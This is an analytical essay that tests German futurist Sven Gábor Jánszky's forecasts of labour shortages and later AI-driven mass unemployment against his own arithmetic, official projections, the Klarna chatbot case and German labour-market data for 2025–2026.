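# Sven Gábor Jánszky's forecast that labour shortages, not AI mass unemployment, await Germany

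## The forecast of full employment and its arithmetic, 2014 to 2022

Sven Gábor Jánszky, born in 1973, is a German futurist, author and speaker who heads the 2b AHEAD ThinkTank, a private trend research institute. Since at least 2014 he has argued that Germans are wrong to worry about mass unemployment. The baby boomers, the large birth cohorts of the mid-1950s to the late 1960s, are retiring, and far fewer young people are replacing them. Jánszky concluded that Germany was heading for full employment, a labour market in which almost everyone who wants a job has one, and that by 2025 employers would be short of millions of workers. He did not expect full employment to last for ever. In the 2010s he thought computers would replace jobs by the million from around 2050, but by April 2025 he had brought that date forward to 2035.

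Jánszky described his method to Lisa Wagner in *A look into the future*, an undated interview that must be from about 2022, since it treats 2032 as ten years away. His institute interviews people whose decisions he thinks will shape the future most, namely politicians and heads of strategy or technology at large companies. The researchers summarise these people's predictions, show them the summary, ask them to reconsider, and then do another round. Social scientists call this type of procedure a Delphi survey. Jánszky calls the result the "likeliest picture of the future". He limits it to roughly ten years, the span over which he thinks one can follow a chain of causes from today's decisions.

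Jánszky sells companies advice on surviving a labour shortage, which gives him a commercial reason to forecast a large one. *Sven Gabor Janszky's HR strategy book wins award*, from his speakers' agency 5 Sterne Redner, presents his book on recruiting as the basis of his talks and of his strategies for hiring and staff development. His commercial interest does not make the forecast wrong, and its underlying number came from a public agency. His interviews also probably matter less here than one might expect, because a strategy chief knows where her company will invest but has no special knowledge of how many Germans will retire by 2025. Jánszky used published projections for that.

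### Why Germany expected to run short of workers

For decades, German labour-market policy focused on mass unemployment. Katharina Müller (2026), a professor of social policy in Mannheim, calls the later shift to worrying about labour shortages a paradigm change. The shift resulted from the population's age structure. West Germany alone recorded 1.36 million births in 1964, while unified Germany recorded 692,989 in 2023.

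The Federal Employment Agency turned this into figures for the potential labour force, meaning everyone in the country who works, seeks work or could be drawn into work. In BWP's *Alle Chancen nutzen, um dem Fachkräftemangel entgegenzuwirken* (2011), an interview in a vocational training journal, the agency's head, Frank-Jürgen Weise, put it at 44.6 million people in 2010, 43.1 million in 2015, 41.0 million in 2020 and 38.1 million in 2025. The fall from 2010 to 2025 is 6.5 million, the number on which Jánszky has based his forecast ever since. In 2011 Weise saw bottlenecks in certain occupations and regions but no general shortage yet.

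A skilled-worker shortage (*Fachkräftemangel*) exists when employers in an occupation cannot fill jobs with qualified people on the terms they offer. It can exist alongside unemployment when the unemployed lack the skills employers need or live far from the jobs, which economists call mismatch. A worker gap, by contrast, is a projection of the number of workers employers will want in a future year minus the number who will be available. It cannot be counted directly, unlike vacancies, which are the jobs employers are trying to fill at the time of a survey.

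Karl Brenke, an economist at the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW), thought the alarm about a shortage of skilled workers was premature. He opened his paper in the BBSR's conference volume *Fachkräftemangel. Ein neues, demografisch bedingtes Phänomen?* (2012) by calling the shortage a ghost haunting Germany. Kolodziej (2012) sets out Brenke's reasons in *Fachkräftemangel in Deutschland*, a briefing for the German parliament. In August 2010 industry still employed some 300,000 fewer people than before the financial crisis. In nearly all the skilled occupations Brenke examined, there were more unemployed people than vacancies. Pay for skilled workers was rising no faster than pay for other workers, whereas a shortage should have made it rise faster. The number of engineering and science students was growing fast. He found signs of scarcity only in medicine, nursing and a few manufacturing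 trades. According to Müller, he thought a glut of skilled workers was the more likely danger.

Klaus Zimmermann, then president of Brenke's own institute, replied that the demographic slump from 2015 would make the shortage the dominant topic of the labour market, and that the usual indicators were poor at detecting it early. The two men were partly discussing different periods, since Brenke had looked only four or five years ahead. But Brenke's objection that he knew of no sound procedure for calculating a gap in skilled workers, because so many factors change in both supply and demand, also applies to forecasts for 2025. Zimmermann, who disagreed with Brenke about nearly everything else, also told parliament that the instruments and data were inadequate.

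### The foreword of 2014

Jánszky (2014) shows little of this doubt. *Das Recruiting-Dilemma* ("The Recruiting Dilemma") is a work of fiction for personnel managers with a non-fiction foreword. The story opens on 10 April 2025 in a hotel in Tashkent, where a personnel chief from Munich has gone to look for staff after failing to find them among mothers, the over-60s and the usual countries of emigration. The foreword forecasts that up to 6.5 million people who now work will leave the labour market. After allowing for current unemployment, jobs lost to automation and programmes to recruit skilled workers, it arrives at a shortage of 2.0 to 5.2 million people in 2025. Jánszky wrote that full employment means employees have five to ten job offers at any time, but that he could hardly think of a worse prospect for companies.

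Jánszky expected power to shift from employers to employees. While unemployment was high, companies could hire from the many people waiting for work, but once there were few left, employees would set the terms. His example was the signal box at Mainz, where in 2013 the railway ran out of specialised signallers because some were ill and others on holiday. None of them felt obliged to come back early, and trains bypassed the city for weeks. He predicted the same for most German industries within ten years. Mainz illustrates well how much an employer can depend on a few irreplaceable specialists, but it is weak evidence for the whole economy. Germany had plenty of unemployed people in 2013, but the railway could not use them as signallers. This kind of mismatch between workers and jobs can arise whether the labour force is growing or shrinking.

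He derived several secondary forecasts from the shift in power. Long-term employment, the dominant form in 2014, would fall to about 30 to 40 percent after 2020, and the self-employed would double their share to about 20 percent. Up to 40 percent of the working population would be on fixed-term contracts in 2025. He called these people project workers (*Projektarbeiter*), sought-after workers who move from one fixed-term job to the next by choice. He knew that labour-market politicians called such conditions precarious, but he thought they had missed what many people wanted. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, took the contrary view in *Fachkräfte sichern*, arguing that precarious work makes it harder to secure skilled workers and that policy should reduce it.

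Even if Jánszky is right about the shortage, his inference from it is open to doubt. A worker with ten offers can hop between them, but she can also ask for a permanent contract, and an employer afraid of losing her has good reason to grant it. The book itself describes such employers, which it calls "caring companies" and which court their staff with benefits such as help in finding a job for a partner.

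### The studies behind the figures

In the foreword Jánszky attributes his estimate of the gap to "various studies", which he names only in notes further back in the book. According to Kolodziej, the Federal Employment Agency's position paper *Perspektive 2025* cited studies projecting a shortage of 2 million skilled workers by 2020 and 5.2 million by 2030. Jánszky's two figures are the same, so he probably took his range from that passage, though the match does not prove it. If he did, he merged estimates for 2020 and 2030 into one range for 2025. The Social Democrats used the 5.2 million figure with nearly the opposite meaning. They wrote that Germany could mobilise up to that many additional skilled workers by 2025 by training young people and the low-skilled better and giving women and older people better chances.

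The 6.5 million figure also covers more people than just Jánszky's "people who now work". It measures the potential labour force, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, in *Fachkräfteengpässe und Fachkräftemangel in Deutschland* (2014), define as the employed, the unemployed and a hidden reserve of people who might take a job. That labour force would fall by 6.5 million only if little else changed. In *Rückgang und Alterung sind nicht mehr aufzuhalten*, Fuchs, Söhnlein and Weber of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the agency's research arm, put the purely demographic loss between 2008 and 2025 at 6.7 million people. When they allowed for more women in work, longer working lives and net immigration of 100,000 people a year, all of which they expected, the loss shrank to about 3.5 million.

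The agency made similar calculations of what policy could add to the workforce by 2025. It estimated that retirement at 67, already law, would add about 930,000 people. Net immigration of 200,000 a year from 2015 would add 0.8 million full-time workers. More women in work, and longer hours for those in part-time jobs, could add between 0.7 and 2.1 million. The agency published the 6.5 million figure as an argument for acting, together with a list of ways to avoid that result.

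Much the same holds for the projections of Prognos, an economic research firm that worked for the Bavarian employers' association vbw. Kolodziej reports that Prognos calculated a gap of 3 million people in 2015 and around 5 million in 2030 if nobody took countermeasures. In March 2014, the year before the first of those dates, the parliamentary researchers found experts agreed that Germany had no general shortage of skilled workers, only occupations in which posts stayed open for a long time. Prognos revised its figures for vbw's *Arbeitslandschaft 2040* (2015), adjusting its estimate of labour demand for digitisation and projecting a gap of 3.9 million in 2040. vbw's *Arbeitslandschaft 2025* (2019) gave a gap of up to 2.9 million for 2025, the target year of Jánszky's forecast.

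Another candidate is *Deutschland 2020*, by the consultancy McKinsey, which shows most clearly where such gaps come from. It starts from 32.2 million workers in 2006, counted as full-time equivalents. Demographic change, softened by reforms such as the higher retirement age, reduces this by 1.2 million to 31.0 million by 2020, assuming net immigration of 100,000 a year and the participation rates of 2006. If the economy grows by 1.7 percent a year, employers want 33.4 million workers and the gap is 2.4 million. At 3.0 percent they want 37.1 million and the gap is 6.1 million. Ageing accounts for half of the smaller gap but only a fifth of the larger one, and the rest comes from the extra demand that growth is assumed to create.

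Other government researchers expected a milder outcome. In *Qualifikations- und Berufshauptfeldprojektionen bis 2025*, Zika and Helmrich compared labour supply with demand and concluded that underemployment could fall to about a quarter of its level at the time if workers had the skills employers wanted. That would still leave more people than jobs. Their earlier projection, summarised by Kolodziej, showed 2 million too many workers in production and too few in the professions and health care. On their figures, Germany would come close to full employment and have serious shortages in some occupations, but would not lack millions of workers overall.

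### The worked sum

Jánszky gave his own arithmetic in *Scotty, beam me into the meeting!*, an article for the office-furniture maker Wiesner-Hager. The article is undated, but it describes 2020 as in the future and 2025 as about ten years away, so he must have written it in the mid-2010s. He wrote that over the next ten years, the number of people retiring in Germany would exceed the number of young people joining the labour market by 6.5 million. He set four smaller numbers against that figure.

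| Step | Change (millions) | Jobs still unfilled (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Retirements in excess of new entrants | +6.5 | 6.5 |
| Jobs lost to digitisation | −1.0 | 5.5 |
| Qualified unemployed people who find work | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| Qualified foreigners who find work | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Part-time workers who go full-time | −0.8 | 2.4 |

He rounded the remainder to "two to three million jobs" that employers cannot fill.

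It helps to write the sum out in general form. Suppose that at the start there are *J* jobs and somebody is working in each of them. Ten years later automation has removed *A* jobs, so *J* − *A* remain. Net retirements *R* have reduced the workers, while unemployed people *U*, immigrants *M* and extra hours from part-timers *P* have added to them, which makes *J* − *R* + *U* + *M* + *P*. Subtract the workers from the jobs, and *J* drops out:

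gap = *R* − *A* − *U* − *M* − *P*

Displacement, the loss of jobs to machines or software, is one of four subtractions in Jánszky's calculation, and it is smaller than the one for hiring unemployed people. He otherwise holds demand for labour constant. The calculation leaves out economic growth or contraction, new occupations, and the possibility that employers who cannot find staff will give up, move abroad or buy machines they would not otherwise have bought. Growth alone accounts for a difference of 3.7 million jobs between McKinsey's two scenarios, which is more than the total left after Jánszky's four subtractions.

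If the other figures in the sum stayed the same, digitisation would have to remove 3.4 million jobs in ten years, rather than the 1 million Jánszky assumed, to close the gap. That is about 8 percent of the 43.1 million people the Federal Employment Agency expected in the potential labour force of 2015, compared with a little over 2 percent under his assumption. Jánszky did not show how he derived the 1 million, although his claim that automation fills gaps rather than causing mass unemployment depends on that figure staying small.

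Some of the other entries are shaky too, and they err in both directions. Part-time employees in Germany worked 18.5 hours a week on average, by the agency's figures, so one who moves to a 38-hour week adds only about half a worker. Unless Jánszky was already counting in full-time equivalents, his 0.8 million should be nearer 0.4 million, and the gap rises to 2.8 million. The opening figure matters far more. Replacing the 6.5 million with the 3.5 million that Fuchs and colleagues arrived at, and removing the entry for foreigners because the institute had already counted immigration, leaves a gap of 0.2 million. This is only a rough check, because the periods do not match exactly. Still, some immigration, more women in work and later retirement are enough to make the gap almost disappear.

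Jánszky wrote that the jobs would stay empty "because many people lack the necessary know-how", but in his calculation they stay empty because there are too few people. If know-how is the obstacle, some of the unemployed will remain unemployed, and Germany has a skills mismatch rather than a shortage of workers. He seems to have held both views, since one chapter of *Das Recruiting-Dilemma* is titled "Unemployed despite full employment".

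### Five million jobs, and the year 2050

By about 2022, when he spoke to Wagner, Jánszky had doubled his estimate of the shortage. He told her that the German labour market would have 6.5 million fewer people in 2025 than in 2015, leaving "about 5 million unfilled positions". He did not repeat the deductions, which had come to 4.1 million in his earlier calculation. A shortage of 5 million implies deductions of only 1.5 million. The new figure is near the top of his 2014 range and well above the 2.9 million that Prognos had by then given as the upper limit for 2025.

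Jánszky also applied the agency's figure of 6.5 million to a different period. It covered 2010 to 2025, but he moved the starting year without changing the number, as he had already done in the mid-2010s article, which applies the figure to "the next ten years". From 2015 to 2025 the agency's series falls from 43.1 to 38.1 million, a loss of 5.0 million before any deductions. Correcting the period alone would reduce the result of the worked sum from 2.4 million to 0.9 million.

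His picture of working life had hardly changed in eight years. Anyone with a halfway decent education would hear from a headhunter every two weeks. Forty percent would decline the offers and stay in their jobs, 20 percent would be self-employed, and 40 percent would be project workers who move between companies for more money.

Some years before the interview, Jánszky had told the furniture maker's readers that the shortage would last only "about 20 to 25 years" and that afterwards, in around 2050, computers would replace millions of jobs. The interview leaves this out. The two figures are consistent if the 20 to 25 years begin in about 2025, but counted from the time of writing, the period would end between 2035 and 2040. Jánszky gave no calculation for either figure, and 2050 was more than thirty years away, far beyond the ten years for which he considers forecasting possible.

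The limit does not seem to have mattered much to him then. The 2014 foreword promises a life without the fear of losing one's job and mentions no end to it. In *2025* (Abicht and Jánszky, 2013), a book on working life, he and the personnel expert Lothar Abicht tell the story of a working day in that year. A 2b AHEAD analysis of strategies for full employment, which his agency, 5 Sterne Redner, summarises in *New trend analysis from 2b AHEAD*, looks as far as 2030. There he treats automation as necessary for whole industries to cope with the lack of skilled workers, and he expects people and machines to be colleagues, not competitors.

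## After generative AI: mass unemployment from 2035

Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or speech, came into wide public use with ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2025 Jánszky still expected years of full employment and millions of unfilled jobs, but he now expected mass unemployment immediately afterwards, from 2035. He set this out in *The Future of AI and Digitalisation*, an interview published on 10 April 2025 on the blog of d.velop, a German software company at whose conference he was to speak that June.

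### The interview of April 2025

Jánszky predicts that for about five years AI will mainly affect work that people do through language, including education, politics, and buying and selling, because software can now speak and write faster than they can, and sometimes better. He expects language models to be applied next to molecules, beginning with proteins, and to yield new materials between 2030 and 2035. He also predicts "new elements in the periodic table", but rearranging molecules cannot produce new elements. He says people will still make the decisions in these years, though by 2035 no company will make one without advice from AI, and consultants like him will brief the client's AI instead of the client. Around 2040, he says, billions of AI systems could run the basic processes of the economy and society, and production would no longer need people.

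His labour-market forecast follows the same timeline. Until 2035, AI will take over more and more tasks while the baby boomers retire. Each year, more than twice as many people will retire as start work. Germany will therefore have virtually full employment and five to six million unfilled jobs, and Germans will be glad of the help from AI. In 2035, the boomers will have retired, and as many people will start work as retire. But technology will keep advancing, which "will inevitably lead to mass unemployment" unless people work shorter hours.

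Jánszky says mass unemployment will "inevitably" come, although his institute claims to predict only the most likely future. He doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, either by 2035 or later. The date has a firmer basis in demographics, since the youngest boomers, born in the late 1960s, reach the retirement age of 67 in about 2035. But that explains only when the supply of workers will stop shrinking so fast, and mass unemployment would have to come from technology.

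### An earlier end to the shortage

| When Jánszky made the forecast | Unfilled jobs | Start of mass job losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2.0 to 5.2 million in 2025 | none mentioned |
| Mid-2010s | 2 to 3 million after ten years | around 2050 |
| About 2022 | about 5 million in 2025 | none mentioned |
| April 2025 | 5 to 6 million in the decade up to 2035 | 2035 |

Jánszky's estimate of the gap's size has barely changed since about 2022, but he has moved its date. In 2025, the year for which he had forecast the shortage, he told d.velop that it would come in the decade ahead and did not mention the earlier forecast. He also moved the end of the shortage earlier, from around 2050 to 2035. That change may be smaller than it looks, because his mid-2010s article can be read as already predicting an end between 2035 and 2040.

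Generative AI may have changed Jánszky's mind, but he attributes the coming unemployment to "technological development" and does not explain the new date. Demography cannot explain it, since the boomers' retirement dates were already predictable in the mid-2010s. AI had changed a great deal since then, and he spends much of the interview on language models. His institute had also expected less of AI before. *New 2b AHEAD Trend Study*, an undated notice from his speakers' agency, 5 Sterne Redner, summarises a study in which AI systems are normal by 2030 and make daily work easier "by a few tasks".

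Alternatively, Jánszky may simply have attached the turning point to a date he was already using. The year 2035 was exactly ten years away, the limit of what he considers possible to forecast. His institute had studied how companies would make decisions in 2035, and his talk in June was to describe a day in the life of someone in that year. Generative AI is the more likely explanation, but this is an inference from the timing.

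### Whether the shortage can last until 2035

A rough calculation illustrates how much the forecast depends on the speed of AI. A gap of five to six million jobs over ten years is about 550,000 a year. Germany had more than 46 million people in work in 2024, according to Rinne (2024), a labour economist at the IZA research institute in Bonn, so 550,000 is about 1.2 percent of all jobs. If AI removed that many more jobs than it created each year, no gap would open. That rate is five and a half times the loss of 100,000 jobs a year to digitisation that Jánszky had allowed for in the mid-2010s.

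A constant pace is hard to reconcile with his view that AI could run the economy by about 2040. Suppose instead that AI removes 100,000 jobs in the first year, again net of new jobs, and that this annual loss grows by 100,000 each year. Suppose also that retirements exceed entries by 550,000 a year until 2035 and equal them after that.

| Year | Workers lost since 2025 (millions) | Jobs lost to AI since 2025 (millions) | Result (millions) |
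|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 unfilled jobs |
| 2030 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 unfilled jobs |
| 2033 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 unfilled jobs |
| 2035 | 5.5 | 5.5 | balance |
| 2037 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 2.3 too few jobs |
| 2040 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 too few jobs |

The result follows the same pattern as Jánszky's forecast, with a shortage first, a turning point in 2035 and mass unemployment after that. But the shortage never exceeds 1.25 million, and it would end before 2035 if AI removed jobs any faster.

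A large labour shortage in 2035 is hard to reconcile with mass unemployment soon afterwards. When as many people enter the workforce as retire, the number of vacant jobs stops growing, but existing vacancies remain. If employers lacked five to six million workers in 2035, AI would have to remove that many jobs before there were fewer jobs than workers, and millions more to cause mass unemployment. That would take years, unless AI had little effect on employment for a decade and an enormous effect immediately afterwards.

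This difficulty would disappear if Jánszky's five to six million were the shortage left after AI had taken over some of the work, but he does not say whether it is. His ratio of two people retiring for each one who starts work suggests it is not. At that ratio, a yearly loss of 550,000 workers means 1.1 million people leaving and 550,000 starting, which is plausible for a country with roughly 700,000 births a year. Retirements alone can therefore produce his figure, with nothing deducted for AI or immigration. In that case, five to six million is the shortage Germany would have without AI, and it cannot also be the number of jobs that stay empty as AI takes over more tasks.

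### Klarna and the firm with 62 AI agents

The forecast also depends on which jobs employers hand over to AI, and why. Jánszky gives examples in 2b AHEAD's *2030 So arbeiten wir in der Zukunft* ("2030: how we will work in the future"), slides for the German IT company Bechtle. The slides are undated, but they include Sora, a video generator that OpenAI first showed in February 2024. On one slide he asks how long it took to shoot a Sora film and answers "20 seconds". He says AI is coming, although nobody wished for it, because it is cheaper and better.

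Neither reason depends on a lack of workers. Some companies buy software because they cannot find a clerk, but a company that buys it because it costs less than a clerk will do so whether or not the clerk is about to retire. The slides contain nothing about a labour shortage, though Jánszky may have discussed it in the talk. They advertise a free webinar on AI strategy, whereas in 2014 he was advising employers on how to attract scarce staff.

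One of his examples is a health-sector firm with 25 employees. It tested AI tools for nine months without result, but seven months later it had 62 connected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Jánszky credits the firm with "500%" in winning customers and with running "60%" on AI, but he defines neither percentage. The 60 percent could refer to tasks, processes or working hours, which would have quite different implications for employment. He mentions no dismissals, so the firm may well have used AI to grow with its existing staff, which would fit his forecast. The firm may not be typical. Irina Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) reported an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return.

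His best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. For 2023 he lists 2.3 million customer enquiries handled by its chatbot, two-thirds of the total, and adds "700 employees laid off". Klarna announced its figures in February 2024 and did not announce any layoffs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company equated the chatbot's work with that of 700 full-time workers and expected a gain of $40 million. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that these were not Klarna employees. Klarna buys customer service from outside providers, and the average number of agents it needed had fallen from 3,000 to just over 2,000. It had cut about 800 of its own staff in 2022, none of them customer service agents, after investors' mood changed. Siemiatkowski complained that people were confusing the two events, and Jánszky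 may have done the same.

Klarna's account is closer to filling gaps than the slide is. A spokeswoman told Gizmodo that when one client needs less support, the providers assign their agents to another. Klarna had also stopped hiring and was letting its own workforce shrink as people left. In a country where a large generation is retiring, companies could cut many jobs this way without dismissing anyone. But if most clients install chatbots at about the same time, the providers will have nowhere to reassign their agents.

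Klarna later changed course, at least partly. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, it began with a trial group working from home, in what he called an Uber-type arrangement, and he hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents. So some of the new hiring would move existing work to different people. Later that month Floyd March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had clarified his remarks, and concluded that the company was not giving up on AI. In September 2026 Tim Reinboth (2026) found in *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job*, in the German magazine Krautreporter, that Klarna was again hiring for customer service.

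AI was cheaper at Klarna, but the chief executive concluded that pursuing low costs had made the service worse. This weakens Jánszky's slide more than his forecast, because a chatbot from 2024 is poor evidence of what software will be able to do in 2035.

### Too few nurses and too many clerks

The arithmetic above assumes that any worker can do any job. Jánszky expects AI to affect language work first, including much office work and customer service, but many of the hard-to-fill jobs are elsewhere. Rinne expects an ageing society to need more staff in health, nursing and social services. 5 Sterne Redner reports that Jánszky also called for "social innovations" in nursing, the trades and rural services, so he once seemed to accept that machines would not be enough there.

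AI could therefore put office workers out of work well before 2035 while hospitals still cannot find nurses. Germany already has a version of this problem for reasons other than AI. Meier (2026), an economist at the ifo Institute in Munich, describes a shortage of skilled workers in many industries alongside short-time work and job cuts in chemicals and car-making. A national total could show balance despite both problems, because it would offset the surplus of workers in one industry against the shortage in another.

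Some of the labour shortage could last beyond 2035 even if Jánszky is right about mass unemployment. People born in 1964, the peak year of the baby boom, turn 80 in 2044, so demand for care is likely to keep growing for years after the number of people entering the workforce matches the number retiring.

### The four-hour day

Jánszky sees two possibilities after 2035. Either millions of people will be unemployed, or everyone will work less, perhaps four hours a day or two days a week. He would welcome the free time. He told d.velop that he has plenty of projects he wants to carry out, and that other people might turn to art, sport or spiritual gatherings.

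Cutting everyone's working day from eight hours to four spreads the same work over twice as many people, so it makes sense as a cure for unemployment only if AI has removed about half of all paid work. In the illustration above, 40.5 million people would share 34 million jobs in 2040, and cutting a 40-hour week to about 34 hours would employ them all. Jánszky must be expecting AI to replace far more work than it would take to end the labour shortage. His proposal also reverses his advice for the years before, when he wanted part-timers to go full-time. And shorter hours spread work only among people who can do it, so they would not help a hospital that cannot find enough nurses.

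Jánszky thinks people's view of humanity determines whether they welcome this future. Optimists look forward to more creativity, and pessimists fear that people will get bored and degenerate. He does not discuss pay, which will probably matter more to most people. If AI makes companies productive enough, they could pay a full wage for half the hours, but they would need a reason to do it. Jánszky himself argued in 2014 that employers set the terms when unemployment is high. He expects that from 2035 there will not be enough paid work for everyone, so employees would be asking for a four-hour day at full pay when they had the least power to get it.

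## The German labour market when the forecast fell due

Jánszky forecast full employment and two to five million unfilled jobs for 2025. That year Germany had almost three million registered unemployed people and about one million vacancies. AI had little to do with this error. Far more people were available for work than he had expected, and companies were hiring less after three weak years for the economy.

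### Employment, unemployment and vacancies

In 2025, an average of 45.98 million people had work and 2.95 million were unemployed, according to a March forecast by the IAB (2026). In 2014, when *Das Recruiting-Dilemma* appeared, the Federal Employment Agency counted about 2.9 million unemployed. The unemployment rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2014, but only because the workforce had grown.

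The labour market had improved little by late 2026. In *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026), the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) reported 51,000 more unemployed people than a year earlier. The IAB's vacancy survey (2026) showed 87,700 fewer vacancies in the third quarter than a year earlier.

| | Jánszky's forecast for 2025 | Outcome in 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
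| Unfilled jobs | 2.0 to 5.2 million (made in 2014), about 5 million (made in about 2022) | 1.04 million vacancies in the third quarter | 952,100 vacancies in the third quarter |
| Unemployed people | full employment | 2.95 million | 2.94 million in November |
| Unemployment rate | no figure | 6.3 percent | 6.2 percent in November |

The forecast came closest to the truth in late 2022. *Mismatch und Personalpolitik in Zeiten von Wirtschaftsschwäche und Transformation* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Terzenbach, 2025) puts the peak at two million vacancies, in the fourth quarter of that year. Unemployment averaged 2.4 million in 2022, so there were about 120 unemployed people for every 100 vacancies. Around that time, Jánszky was predicting about five million unfilled positions. Vacancies would have had to more than double by 2025, but they roughly halved. INSM, an employer-funded campaign group,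 quotes IAB figures in *Nur 1,03 Mio. offene Stellen in Deutschland* (2025) that show 288 unemployed people for every 100 vacancies in the third quarter of 2025.

### Why vacancies are not the same as a worker gap

The IAB asks employers which jobs they are trying to fill, including jobs they have not reported to the employment agency. It had answers from 8,033 employers for the third quarter of 2026. About 84 percent of the jobs were already empty, and the rest were for a later start.

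A count of vacancies can be higher or lower than a worker gap. It includes ordinary turnover, such as a job left open for a month between a resignation and the successor's start. But it misses jobs that employers have given up on filling, and those they never created because they expected to find nobody. A country could therefore lack millions of workers and still have few vacancies.

But this is a poor defence of Jánszky's forecast. He spoke of "unfilled positions" and of jobs that employers cannot fill, and those should show up as vacancies. Even two million, the bottom of his 2014 range, would also have required about one unadvertised job for every advertised one. If employers had wanted that many more workers, unemployment would probably not have risen by 161,000 in 2025.

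KOFA, a centre for skilled labour at the employer-funded German Economic Institute, publishes a narrower measure, the number of vacancies for which no suitably qualified unemployed person exists. KOFA's *Jahresrückblick 2025* (2026) puts this at about 370,000 for 2025, less than a fifth of Jánszky's lowest figure. Qualified unemployed people outnumbered vacancies, 1.25 million to 1.11 million, but many had trained for other occupations. KOFA uses its own database, so its vacancy total differs from the IAB's. KOFA's *Fachkräftereport März 2026* (2026) reports that the number of vacancies without a match had fallen to 357,000, which KOFA attributes to the weak economy.

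### Why the labour force grew

Jánszky's figure of 6.5 million came from the Federal Employment Agency's projection that the potential labour force would shrink to 38.1 million by 2025. The IAB puts the actual figure at 48.66 million. Statisticians have revised the series since the projection, so the difference of more than ten million is not exact, and comparing the changes is safer. The agency expected the potential labour force to fall by 2.9 million between 2020 and 2025, but it grew by 1.2 million.

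In the IAB's March forecast for 2026, the workforce shrinks by only 40,000, although ageing alone would remove 470,000 people. Immigration adds 170,000, and another 260,000 come from people in Germany being more likely to work. Ageing is thus about as strong as Jánszky assumed, since 6.5 million over the agency's fifteen years is 433,000 a year. His forecast failed because other changes offset the effect of ageing.

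Immigration was the biggest surprise. According to the Federal Statistical Office, about six million more people moved to Germany than left it between 2015 and 2025. Net immigration was about 1.1 million in 2015, when many refugees came from Syria, and almost 1.5 million in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fuchs and colleagues had allowed for 100,000 a year, but the actual average was more than five times that.

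Jánszky's calculation included only 0.8 million qualified foreigners finding work. The number of foreigners in jobs with social insurance was below three million in 2015. It reached a record 5.97 million in April 2026, according to *Ausländische Beschäftigte stabilisieren den deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article in the German trade press. The increase of more than three million is about four times his figure, but it includes some people in unskilled work, which he left out. Immigrants also create jobs by spending money, so three million extra workers reduce a shortage by less than three million.

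Jánszky's calculation left out the possibility that more women would take jobs and that people would retire later. According to official labour-force surveys, the employment rate of women aged 15 to 64 rose from about 70 percent in 2014 to 74 percent in 2024, and the rate for people aged 55 to 64 rose from about 66 to 75 percent.

Jánszky expected 0.8 million part-timers to go full-time. Instead, the share of employees working part-time rose from 38.7 percent in 2019 to 39.9 percent in 2025. But the average part-timer's week lengthened from 17.6 to 18.7 hours. Across 16.9 million part-timers, the extra 1.1 hours equal almost half a million full-time jobs, about as much work as the 0.8 million switching to full-time would have added. Some of the increase in hours reflects the declining share of mini-jobs, which have very short hours.

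Jánszky also subtracted 1.5 million unemployed people whom he expected to find work, but about as many people were unemployed in 2025 as in 2014. Many unemployed people did find jobs in those years, but others became unemployed.

### Shortages alongside three million unemployed

German industry has had too few orders. The economy shrank in 2023 and 2024 and grew by only 0.2 percent in 2025, while exports fell. Industry excluding construction lost 140,000 employees that year, and in March the IAB expected it to lose about as many again in 2026. Temporary employment agencies, which supply many factories, had already lost nearly 12 percent of their workers in 2024. Business service firms are also cutting jobs, and they account for much of the recent fall in vacancies, according to *IAB-Monitor Arbeitskräftebedarf 2/2026* (Ketheeswaran 2026).

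Meanwhile, public services, education and health together gained 210,000 employees in 2025, partly because Germany is expanding childcare and partly because an older population needs more care. For years, the Federal Employment Agency's lists of shortage occupations have included nurses, childcare workers, professional drivers and several building trades. A laid-off machine operator needs years of training to become a nurse, so job losses in one part of the economy do little to relieve shortages in another.

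Fitzenberger and colleagues describe this mismatch in terms of qualifications and location. Most vacancies require vocational training or a degree, but more than 60 percent of the long-term unemployed have no vocational qualification. Unemployment among the low-skilled is about 20 percent, roughly six times the rate among people with training or a degree. Few working people in Germany move for a job, because housing in prosperous regions is expensive and a partner may have to give up a job.

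Mismatch can even occur within a single company. In 2024, firms that could not fill skilled posts were more likely than other firms to have dismissed people, even after allowing for industry, size and region. A car supplier that is changing its products may need software developers and have too many metalworkers.

Some companies have also kept staff they do not currently need, which economists call labour hoarding, because they fear they will not find these workers again when orders recover. The IAB thinks this is why employment has held up better in downturns since 2009 than before, though it doubts that firms will keep doing so in industries with an unclear future. Short-time work, in which the state replaces part of the lost wages, makes hoarding cheaper. In 2025 it covered 303,000 people who lost about a third of their hours, equivalent to some 100,000 full-time jobs.

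Fitzenberger and colleagues also found that fewer firms had staff leave than in 2022. This could be because firms were hoarding labour, but employees also resign less often when other jobs are scarce. Large companies often shrink as Klarna did, by not replacing people who leave. Most people with a job are therefore fairly safe, while the unemployed find it unusually hard to get work. Jánszky expected the shortage to strengthen workers in general, but in 2025 it mainly protected those who already had jobs.

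There is little sign so far that AI has caused this. The IAB suggests that automation, including AI, may be one reason employment in information and communication began to fall in early 2025. That sector had grown faster than any other since 2015. It lost 8,000 employees in 2025, far fewer than industry did. Jánszky had allowed for a million jobs lost to digitisation. Nobody can count such losses exactly, but total employment was about 700,000 higher in 2025 than in 2019.

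### The project workers who did not appear

Jánszky's predictions about how people would work were less accurate than his predictions about the shortage. He expected about 20 percent of workers to be self-employed, but the share in 2025 was 8 percent, or 3.67 million people, even counting family members who help in a business. The number has been falling since 2012, and in March the IAB expected that in 2026 it would reach its lowest level since 1992.

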